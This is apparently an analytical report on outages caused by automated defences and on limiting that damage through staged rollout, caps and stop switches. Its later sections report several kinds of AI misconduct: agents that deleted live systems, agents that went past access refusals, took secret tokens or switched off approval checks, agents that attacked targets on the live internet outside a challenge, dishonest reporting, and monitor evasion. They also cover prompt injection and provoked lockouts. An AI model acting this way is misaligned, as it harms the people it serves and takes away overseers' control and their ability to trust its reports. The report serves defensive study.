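On 30 July 2024, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack flooded part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with traffic from many machines at once. The effects ranged from stalled Outlook email to trouble ordering on Starbucks' app, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers*. Microsoft initially said an error in its own defences had amplified the attack.

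Microsoft gave a fuller account two days later, summarised in Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024). The defence system had stopped the flood by sending traffic through a filter, but problems began when Microsoft tried to return to normal routing. A power failure at one European site prevented the change there, so traffic within Europe kept passing through the filter. Microsoft judged that this alone would have been harmless, but an unrelated configuration fault also sent traffic from other continents to the same filter, which became congested.

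Engineers ended most of the disruption in just over two hours by rerouting traffic. Full recovery took almost eight hours, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), partly because a device wasn't responding to commands.

Diverting traffic is a reversible action that many people would let software take without human approval. In this case the action was correct, but the means of reversing it failed. A company that relies on being able to undo an action therefore needs to know whether it could still do so during a power cut or when it can't reach part of its network.

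### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model needs a file that lists the traits to examine. Software rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to the whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. Cloudflare (2025) explained that day that the change had put duplicate entries in the file. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the duplicates took the file past a limit of 200. Exceeding the limit crashed the software that handles visitors' requests on newer servers. Older servers kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors.

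An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but it took about three hours to restore most traffic and more than five and a half to restore everything. The database change was reaching servers gradually, so the system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also failed by coincidence. An autonomous defence that classified the outage as an attack might have started blocking legitimate traffic, like the chain reaction Durbin fears.

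The second outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was gradually raising the amount of each request its filter could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

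Switching off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that depended on the older servers and used a common set of security rules stopped working. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Engineers ended the outage after 25 minutes by reversing the change.

The engineers were careful with the change they knew was risky, but sent the seemingly trivial one everywhere at once. A policy that requires approval only for high-impact changes could fail in the same way, because someone first has to recognise which changes are high-impact.

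Cloudflare could repair both faults from its offices because the faults were on its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to reach millions of separate machines. Repair time can therefore depend more on where the damage is than on how quickly the company notices the mistake.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect a coordinated attack or a runaway AI system. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the US government and the companies found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack behind them. The public explanations also differ:

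| What failed | Effect | Explanation given | Was an urgent security fix involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Email down for almost 24 hours | A hidden defect made servers unresponsive under load | Microsoft has not said so |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network, 13 November | Flights grounded nationwide for more than four hours | Work on a telephone company's line led a router to flood the network | No |
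| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Delayed payments | A software bug | Disputed |
| Apple, 17 November | Interruptions to the App Store and other services | An internal update | Apple has not said so |
| National Security Agency (NSA) network, 17 November | Three days of disruption | Systems failed to restart after patching | Yes, according to the intelligence director |

The Microsoft outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says it lasted almost 24 hours. In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) says that the defect caused failures when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Any system could normally have coped with all three. Microsoft said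 AI and AI agents did not cause the outage.

An FAA contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. Silverman (2026) reports in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* that officials had allowed such work during the day because they considered the risk low. The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the shutdown did not cause all of them. The work was neither a security fix nor an automated defence, so the incident provides little evidence about either.

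The NSA outage is the one most clearly linked to defensive work. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches for PHP. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who gave the same explanation. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" as expected, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

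*DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the NSA gave no cause beyond "scheduled routine maintenance". The outage also came 27 days after the PHP team released its emergency patches. Many organisations take longer than that to finish patching, but it left time for testing. Nobody has published how much testing the NSA did, or whether software installed the patches without human approval.

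Some reports connect more of the outages to AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a claim that banks and the NSA blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. The claim comes from a Washington Sun article that relied on three anonymous sources, according to the journalist David McAfee (2026) in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*. The claim may be compatible with JPMorgan's account, since a patch can introduce a software bug, but the bank has not confirmed it.

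Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The FBI's deputy director said investigators had found no sign of malicious activity (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

Separate outages can still become more common for the same reason. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. If one patch in 500 breaks something, a company that installs 50 a month should expect a failure about every ten months. If AI triples the number of flaws found, and so the number of patches, the company should expect a failure about every three months, even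 if each patch is as safe as before. Cutting testing time would make failures even more frequent.

### How often AI chose the harmful action

None of the outages described so far is known to have come from an AI system's decision. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the faulty rule, and the company's analysis distinguishes such rules from the AI models in the same product. At Cloudflare, a bad input file, not a decision by the bot-detection model, disrupted the software around that model.

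The best-known cases in which an AI chose the harmful action involve programming and operations tools, not cyber defences. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it not to change anything. The customer later recovered the data.

In December 2025 Amazon engineers let the company's Kiro agent change a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate the service's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error, saying an employee had broader permissions than intended. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a harmful action but could carry it out only because people had given it the permissions to do so.

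Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI agents cause outages. The low number is also weak evidence that autonomous defence is safe, because few organisations let AI act on important systems without approval. If Defender wrongly isolated one firm's payroll computer, the mistake would probably never become public. A company might also report an AI agent's mistake as a configuration error, as Amazon did.

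The larger outages provide stronger evidence about how changes are delivered. Skilled people made the changes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and their mistakes still spread within minutes. A faulty change written by AI would spread just as fast through the same systems.

### What outages and attacks have cost

Advocates of faster defence argue that a wrong action usually does less harm than a successful attack. Comparing the largest outages with the largest attacks is a rough test of this claim. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two attacks in the table, spread around the world in 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

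| Event | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | $4 billion | Losses worldwide |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10 billion | Damage worldwide |

The CrowdStrike figure comes from Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, the WannaCry figure from the risk-modelling company Cyence, and the NotPetya figure from a White House assessment. Other estimates for WannaCry reach $8 billion. None of these figures is an audited total, and they measure different things. The CrowdStrike estimate omits smaller companies, public bodies and nearly all losses outside the United States, so the full cost was probably higher. On these figures, one faulty update did about as much financial damage as a major attack.

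Per machine, however, WannaCry was much more expensive than CrowdStrike's outage. It infected more than 200,000 computers, with an average loss of up to about $20,000 each. The outage affected 8.5 million computers, about 40 times as many, and even if it cost twice the Parametrix estimate, the average would be about $1,300 each. This fits the earlier calculation, in which acting at once made sense for one server but not for a whole fleet.

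Late patching was also only part of the cause of NotPetya. The attack began with a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so customers who installed that update promptly were among the first victims. The malware then spread using stolen passwords as well as the Windows flaw, so it could infect computers that had the patch. Three famous disasters also can't show how often each kind of loss occurs, and nobody counts the attacks that automatic updates prevent.

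Organisations could have prevented WannaCry while still requiring a person to approve each step of patching. Microsoft released the main patch 59 days before the attack, so an organisation that took 43 days to finish patching, the median in Verizon's 2026 report, would have installed it in time.

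## Can staged rollout limit the damage of a wrong change?

CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed about 8.5 million computers because the company sent it to all of them at once. If it had gone first to a thousand computers, at most a thousand would have needed repair. Staged rollout works well against faults like this, which appear quickly and on many machines. It does little about a patch that fails to fix a flaw or a fault that appears weeks later. Each pause between stages also leaves some machines without the new protection.

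### From the first machines to the last

Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and wants to install the patch for the web server that mishandles negative lengths.

1. **Choose the canary.** The company picks 100 servers that resemble the rest in hardware, software and workload.
2. **Install the patch on those servers only.** The others stay as they are, for comparison.
3. **Watch the health signals for a set time.** For 30 minutes, software compares crashes, failed requests and response times in the two groups.
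4. **Widen or roll back.** If the canary does no worse, the patch goes to 900 more servers and, after another pause, to the remaining 9,000. If the canary does worse, the software restores the old version and alerts an engineer.

Google's *Canarying Releases* shows why it helps to compare the new version's error rate with the old version's. If a new version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point, which is easy to overlook. Comparing the two versions makes the 20% failure rate obvious.

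A computer that has crashed may send no error reports, so a check that only counts errors could pass it as healthy. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that every change to the company's code or settings has to pass. The engineers who write a check can specify what happens when data is missing. For an update to security software, missing data should normally stop the rollout.

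The groups also need to be separate. If the canary servers share a database with the rest, a patch that corrupts it will harm all 10,000. Cloudflare now runs independent copies of one service for different groups of customers, so a fault in one copy is less likely to spread.

Canaries and staged rollouts limit how far a change spreads. Other controls limit how fast software can act, or help stop the damage once it starts.

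| Control | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Tries a change on a small first group | The canary machines may still break |
| Staged rollout | Delivers the change to growing groups, with a check between them | Later groups wait longer for protection |
| Cap | Limits how many actions the software can take in an hour | It blocks correct actions as well as wrong ones |
| Automatic rollback | Restores the earlier version when a health signal worsens | It may not reach a machine that can't start |
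| Stop switch | Halts all further actions | It doesn't undo earlier ones |

Automatic rollback would not have fixed many of the computers that CrowdStrike's rule crashed, because they crashed again at every restart. Releasing the rule to a small canary group first would still have helped, because repairing 100 computers by hand, at 15 minutes each, takes only 25 hours of work.

### How large the canary needs to be

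If a change breaks a share p of machines, a random canary of n machines contains no broken ones with probability

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the change breaks one machine in 200, a canary of 100 machines has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of missing the fault. A canary of 1,000 has about a 0.7% chance.

If none of the n machines fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p. At 95% confidence, that limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n.

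| Machines in the canary | Chance of missing a fault that breaks 1 in 200 | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 3% |
| 300 | 22% | 1% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

One reason to make each stage about ten times as large as the last is that the likely maximum number of failures then stays about the same. After 100 servers run without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3%, so the next 900 should include at most about 27 failures. After 1,000 servers run without a failure, the rate is probably below 0.3%, so the remaining 9,000 in a fleet of 10,000 should also include at most about 27. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) gives a more exact method for sizing each stage so that the total harm from the release is unlikely to exceed a fixed limit.

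The arithmetic assumes that the canary is a random sample. McAfee's faulty update of 2010 hit fewer than 0.5% of its corporate customers, so a random canary of 100 customers would have missed it at least 61% of the time. But the fault affected a particular combination of Windows and antivirus versions. A canary that deliberately included a few machines with each common combination could have caught it with far fewer than 600 in total. A hundred identical laptops from one office would be a much weaker test than the random sample assumed in the table.

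Staged rollout also depends on a broken machine failing during the pause, and on the failure being easy to recognise. Real servers sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, so the software needs a threshold for stopping the release. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) gives the example of a service that should return a certain type of error less than 0.1% of the time, measured over ten minutes. Cloudflare tests such thresholds on data from past incidents to see how soon they would have stopped a bad release.

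Checking more often can produce more false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the software runs it on ten independent batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian of Netflix, 2022) describes tests that let software monitor a canary continuously while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit.

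### When the pauses cost more than they save

In the rollout to 10,000 servers, 900 wait 30 minutes for the patch and 9,000 wait an hour. Together they spend 9,450 server-hours exposed to attack.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers are already exploiting the flaw and each server they take over costs the company $10,000. The patch has a 2% chance of breaking every server it reaches, and each broken server costs $500 to repair. Installing the patch everywhere at once has an expected repair cost of $100,000. If the canary always catches the fault, staging reduces this to $1,000, a saving of $99,000.

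| Share of unpatched servers taken over each hour | Expected cost of the pauses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About $950 | Keep the stages |
| 1 in 1,000 | About $95,000 | Almost equal |
| 1 in 100 | About $945,000 | Install everywhere at once |

In this case, skipping the stages is justified if attackers take over more than about one in 950 unpatched servers each hour. If a broken server cost $5,000 instead of $500, attackers would have to take over servers ten times as fast to justify it.

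Shortening the pauses is often better than removing them. Google's automatic canary checker needs at least five minutes of data (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). Five-minute pauses reduce the exposure to 1,575 server-hours, and skipping the stages then makes sense only if attackers take over more than about one server in 160 each hour. The company would still catch a patch that crashed servers immediately, but might miss one that slowly filled their memory.

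Extra staff can also make a fast rollout safer. In early 2018, Microsoft had to quickly update millions of machines in its Azure cloud because of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Gandalf* that Microsoft set its monitoring software to miss as few faults as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. The company had enough engineers to investigate every alarm.

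The order in which groups receive a change involves a similar trade-off. Cloudflare sends some changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical customers. This protects the critical customers from a faulty change, but if the change is a security fix, they wait longest for protection. A company could instead put a few of its most exposed servers in the canary group and the other exposed servers in the second group.

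For routine patches, half-hour pauses hardly matter because most organisations take weeks to finish patching. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) compares continuous patching with patching on fixed dates, using a model with invented figures in which the average delay is 30 days either way. Monthly patch dates reduce the attack pressure a defence can withstand by about 5%, and dates two months apart by about 17%. Dividing the machines into groups doesn't remove the loss if each group still waits a month between patches.

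### What vendors changed, and what they measured

Security companies update both their programs and the security content, such as detection rules, that tells those programs what to look for. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these stages for its fast-moving content to keep up with attackers.

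Some of the testing also left out new content. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of CrowdStrike's program with the content available at the time, so they couldn't cover rules written later. CrowdStrike describes these rules as data rather than code, but such data crashed Windows in July 2024.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending each new rule to a small canary group and then to successively larger ones. It collects data for a set time after each step and rolls the rule back if computers crash, slow down or suddenly raise many false alerts. Customers can choose where and when they receive new content. CrowdStrike published its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* in August 2024, after it had finished adding the new stages but too early to report how well they worked.

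Customers who choose to wait a day for new rules go without their protection for that day. But the July 2024 update was only meant to collect data, so an hour's pause would probably have done little harm.

Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released software in stages, but a change to settings could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, according to its December 2025 plan, reproduced on Cloudflare's blog (2026). By May 2026 the company had built a tool called Snapstone that releases changes to settings gradually, monitors them and reverses them automatically. If its software receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, each product either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what the company chose for that product in advance.

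Cloudflare says this work would have avoided both of its 2025 outages. That is plausible, since both changes failed quickly on many servers. But the new process covers only "most cases", and unfamiliar failures are harder to prevent than two known ones.

Microsoft has published the most detailed results, although they predate the outages described earlier and any reforms that followed. Its Gandalf system watches Azure rollouts and can stop them automatically. Li and colleagues report that it blocked 99.2% of bad rollouts before they reached production. In eight months it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, and no bad rollout of this type caused a serious outage. About one in 13 of its decisions to stop such an update was wrong, an error that would needlessly delay a security patch.

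Google's results are less precise. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the company's canary checker had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that teams without it had noticeably more. Those teams may have differed in other ways, and it's hard to measure the harm from an outage that never happened. Some users also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version anyway.

False alarms encourage this behaviour. At Meta, they led engineers to stop investigating alerts and sometimes to delete the checks. KL and colleagues report that Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test a proposed check against 30 days of past data. Meta skips some checks on its smallest canaries because they produce too little data to judge, so a small canary limits the damage but may also give less warning.

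### Faults that pass every stage

A patch can run without problems on all 10,000 servers and still leave the flaw open. If the web server patch rejects only a length of minus one, crash rates and response times stay normal, and adding more servers to the canary group won't expose the error. To find it, the company would have to attack the canary servers using lengths such as minus two. Staged rollout therefore can't replace the stricter checks and reviews that catch patch errors that don't disrupt service.

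Some faults appear too late for a staged rollout to catch. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems in Azure showed up within an hour of a rollout, but engineers took more than 32 hours to detect another. In another case, operating systems crashed one to three days after an update because a new driver conflicted with old firmware, the software built into a device. A rollout with two 30-minute pauses would have finished long before either problem appeared.

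Even a slow rollout may not limit the damage from a fault triggered by a date. If a patch fails on 1 January, every machine that received it in December will fail that day, whichever group it was in. Testers might find the fault earlier by setting the clocks forward on a few machines, but only if they think to try it.

Rare inputs cause a similar problem. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's program went unnoticed for five months. Staging the program for longer would not have exposed it, because the rule that triggered the crash didn't exist until July. Computers crashed soon after they received that rule, so staging it would have limited the damage. Companies therefore need to stage both the program and the data it reads.

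A canary run when traffic is light can also miss a fault. Google warns that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load. A patch tested early on a Sunday morning may appear to work, then slow the service on Monday morning. The company could start the canary on Sunday and wait until Monday afternoon to widen the rollout, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### Caps on actions taken one at a time

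Containment actions can't be rolled out in stages, because the software isolates machines one at a time, each in response to a separate alert. A company can, however, stage a new detection rule, as Microsoft does by first running its detectors without letting them act. Once the rule is live everywhere, only a cap on disconnections can limit the damage before somebody notices a mistake.

A Cloudflare failure shows how a series of small actions can add up. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. Because of a badly formed request, the task received a list of every customer's blocks and began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes, and some customers' services became unreachable.

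An engineer then stopped the task, which saved the other blocks but didn't restore the deleted ones. Full recovery took over four more hours. The task was part of Cloudflare's programme to make changes safer, and was replacing work that staff had done by hand.

The task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute on average. A cap of 50 an hour would have limited it to 50 before the engineer stopped it. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare planned a similar safeguard to automatically halt changes that happened too quickly or affected too much of the network.

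A company can base its cap on normal use. Suppose its defence software isolates about two of its 2,000 laptops a day. A cap of 20 an hour would almost never interfere with ordinary work, but if a faulty rule flagged every laptop, the company would lose 20 in the first hour instead of 2,000. The company could set a much lower cap for servers, where even two wrong isolations might stop the business.

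A cap also slows the response to a real attack, as does Zeltser's limit of five workstations per incident. If 300 laptops were infected, 280 would still be connected after the first hour. The software should therefore call the engineer on duty when it nears the cap, and the engineer should be able to raise the cap within minutes. Meanwhile, the software could use milder measures on the remaining laptops, such as blocking connections between them while leaving email working. If nobody is on duty at night, about 140 of the 300 would still be connected after eight hours. The company has to decide beforehand whether that risk is worse than the risk of a false alarm disconnecting all 2,000 laptops.

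## When a defence tool is turned against its owner or exceeds its task

A vendor's accuracy figure for a defence tool leaves out two risks. An attacker may provoke the tool into harming the people it protects, which a SANS Institute student has demonstrated on a test network. An AI agent may also do things nobody asked it to do. The evidence for this second risk comes mostly from programming and attack tasks, but it includes actions against real people and organisations.

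### Provoking the defence

Account lockout is the oldest example of a defence tool being turned against its owner. Many login systems temporarily lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop attackers from guessing. But anyone who knows an employee's username can enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock the employee out. If five wrong attempts lock an account for half an hour, an attacker can make only 240 attempts a day, but those are enough to keep the employee out all day.

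*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a similar weakness in automatic containment. According to CSO Online, Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and simulated an intrusion that met Defender's thresholds for acting. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain (the accounts and machines that a company manages together).

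The test used one small network, so it doesn't show how often the method would work in a company with thousands of accounts. The method also required activity that looked like an intruder already at work, whereas anyone with a username can trigger an account lockout. An intruder with that much access could do plenty of other damage. But Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that if such features aren't configured carefully, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. A thief copying customer records, for example, would gain time if the administrators who could stop the theft couldn't log in.

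Microsoft's figure of 99% precision is a poor measure of this risk. The simulated intrusion used the accounts that Defender disabled, so all 18 actions might count as correct. The figure also comes from customers' networks, where most attackers presumably try to avoid notice. An attacker who wants the tool to react can supply more evidence, so raising the confidence threshold is a weak defence. An attacker can also raise *q*, the chance in the earlier inequality that an action is wrong, so *q* is no longer a fixed property of the tool.

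Limits based on consequences should work better. For example, the software could request approval before disabling the last working administrator account, however strong the evidence. Enriquez calls for system-wide constraints and for safeguards that take account of privileges. A cap on disabled accounts, like the cap on isolated laptops, would be one such constraint.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and tailor its settings and exemptions to their needs. It warned that opting out materially increases risk, because an intruder can do significant damage in a few extra minutes. That is sensible advice for a firm with nobody on duty at night, which is probably at greater risk from an ordinary intrusion than from a provoked lockout. But undoing a lockout requires someone with the right permissions who can still log in.

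### False data and planted text

An attacker can also corrupt the information a defence relies on. If a false report puts a payment company's domain on a shared list of threat indicators, thousands of firewalls might block the company. One contributor supplied most of the indicators in the US sharing programme in 2024. An attacker who deceived that contributor's software could reach every subscriber that blocks automatically. Checking new entries against a list of well-known sites would catch the most disruptive false reports, but would probably miss one about a small supplier.

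In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the emails or files that an AI agent reads. The attacker might instruct a defence agent to close an alert or disable somebody's account.

Newer models resist planted-text attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. The scenarios covered coding and general computer use, so the rates for security work may differ.

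Defence software may face far more than 15 attempts, since attackers can send it as many emails as they like. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one message will usually resist close copies of it. Still, a company should expect some planted text to work eventually, and should limit what the agent could then do. For example, a manipulated agent could lock an analyst out if it controls accounts, but would only mislead the analyst if all it does is summarise alerts.

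Microsoft found this kind of weakness in a tool that runs Anthropic's Claude Code agent on GitHub. Under specific conditions, planted text could expose secrets used in automated software builds.

### Agents that go beyond the task

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

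The combination would be particularly dangerous in a defence agent. If the agent disabled the wrong accounts and left this out of its report, staff would have to find the mistake in separate logs. The episode also shows that a newer model can be worse at staying within its task, which supports Zeltser's rule that what the tool may do alone should be reconsidered after a major change of model.

GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests:

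| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a second AI that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another route after an access error or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious overreach in simulated programming work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

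The first four rows come from deliberately difficult situations, so they don't estimate how often the models overreach in normal use. The last row is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model continue them with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 such flags. They included these cases:

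- A user asked why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.
- A user asked for fake accounts in a test system. When the normal route refused access, Astra tried to add them directly to the database with administrative powers.
- A user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available power and switched off approval for each action.

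The last case is especially relevant to defence because the agent removed an approval point that people might have been relying on.

The monitor raised about one flag per 1,600 tasks. A company whose agents completed 1,000 similar tasks a day would see roughly four flags a week. The monitor could have missed some overreach or flagged harmless actions. In 9.6% of cases, Astra's reasoning showed it was aware that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in real work.

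Clearer instructions can greatly reduce overreach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A defence system should therefore block any action that needs approval until a person approves it, rather than rely on the agent to recognise a valid answer.

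AISI has also seen overreach outside a simulation. It reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of its 122 runs of one security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two. CyberScoop reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done.

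None of these agents was defending a network, so the rates don't directly apply to a product such as Defender, which chooses from a short list of responses. They are more relevant to agents that plan their own response. An agent told to remove an intruder might follow the intruder's connection and attack a server belonging to another victim.

### Why the stakes are higher in defence

An assistant with an employee's permissions can damage only what that employee can reach. By contrast, Microsoft says that the part of Defender that disables accounts in a company's own login system acts by default as the domain controller's system account. It needs this power to lock out an intruder, but could also use it to lock out everyone else. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute argue that safeguards have not kept up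 with the spread of AI agents in this field.

One model may also serve many customers, so a single event could mislead it at all of them. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 daily chance of a serious wrong containment. The table assumes the extreme case, in which all of a model's customers fail together.

| Arrangement | Companies affected at once | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's errors are independent | Usually none, one or two | One company a day on average |
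| All companies share one model | 1,000 | About every 2.7 years |
| Two models with unrelated errors serve 500 companies each | 500 | About every 16 months |

The average is the same in every row, as with the hundred branches earlier, but 1,000 companies failing on the same day would overwhelm the outside specialists who help restore networks. In practice, customers have different settings and machines, so a shared error would probably reach only some of them. A shared product also helps attackers, who can practise on their own copy and reuse any provocation that works.

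### Accounts that no tool may disable

The most direct way to guard against a provoked lockout is to exempt a few accounts from automatic action. Defender allows this, although Microsoft discourages exemptions because they weaken protection. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* explains that an exemption covers attack disruption but not responses triggered by custom detection rules.

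Palo Alto Networks offers similar protection for critical accounts and machines. The company says its policies are on by default, but the lists of protected assets are empty until the customer fills them. By default, all users can also edit the lists, so the company recommends limiting editing to specific roles. Otherwise, an intruder with an ordinary user's access might remove an administrator from the list before triggering the defence.

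A protected account becomes more valuable to steal, because the software won't disable it even when an intruder is using it. A company can reduce this risk by protecting only one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses for daily work, storing their passwords offline and alerting a person whenever someone logs in. The vendors' setup instructions don't replace a test in which someone deliberately provokes the software, which a company could run on a small copy of its network.

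### Making an agent stop

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there were no results to judge it by. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, in which Astra obeyed every explicit refusal but looked for another route after 19% of errors and warnings. A defence system may therefore do better to return a clear refusal than a bare "access denied".

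Failing safely also carries a risk. If an agent stops halfway through removing an intruder, the intruder may keep working with whatever access remains, so the agent needs to alert someone as it stops.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Under his proposal, The Next Web reported, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This would help against a long series of wrong actions, but less against a single one. Defender took 12 seconds to isolate QNET's workstation once it had begun, which is too fast for most people to intervene. The tool must also be unable to disable the authorised person's login.

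OpenAI already uses part of this approach. Its monitoring of Astra inside the company alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also believes, from retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is the company's own judgement, and it covers several safeguards together, so it doesn't show how well a person with a stop switch would do without the other safeguards.

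The monitoring can also pause legitimate work, as Fast Company Middle East reports, and an unnecessary pause in a defence tool could help an attacker. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would still be obvious from the actions alone. A mass disabling of accounts, for example, should be easy to spot.

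### Using more than one tool

Using different defence tools makes them less likely to make the same error at once. A company could use one vendor's product at half its branches and another's at the rest, so that one provocation or faulty model would be less likely to disconnect them all. This works only if the products fail for different reasons. Two vendors may build on the same AI model, and even different models may share some blind spots.

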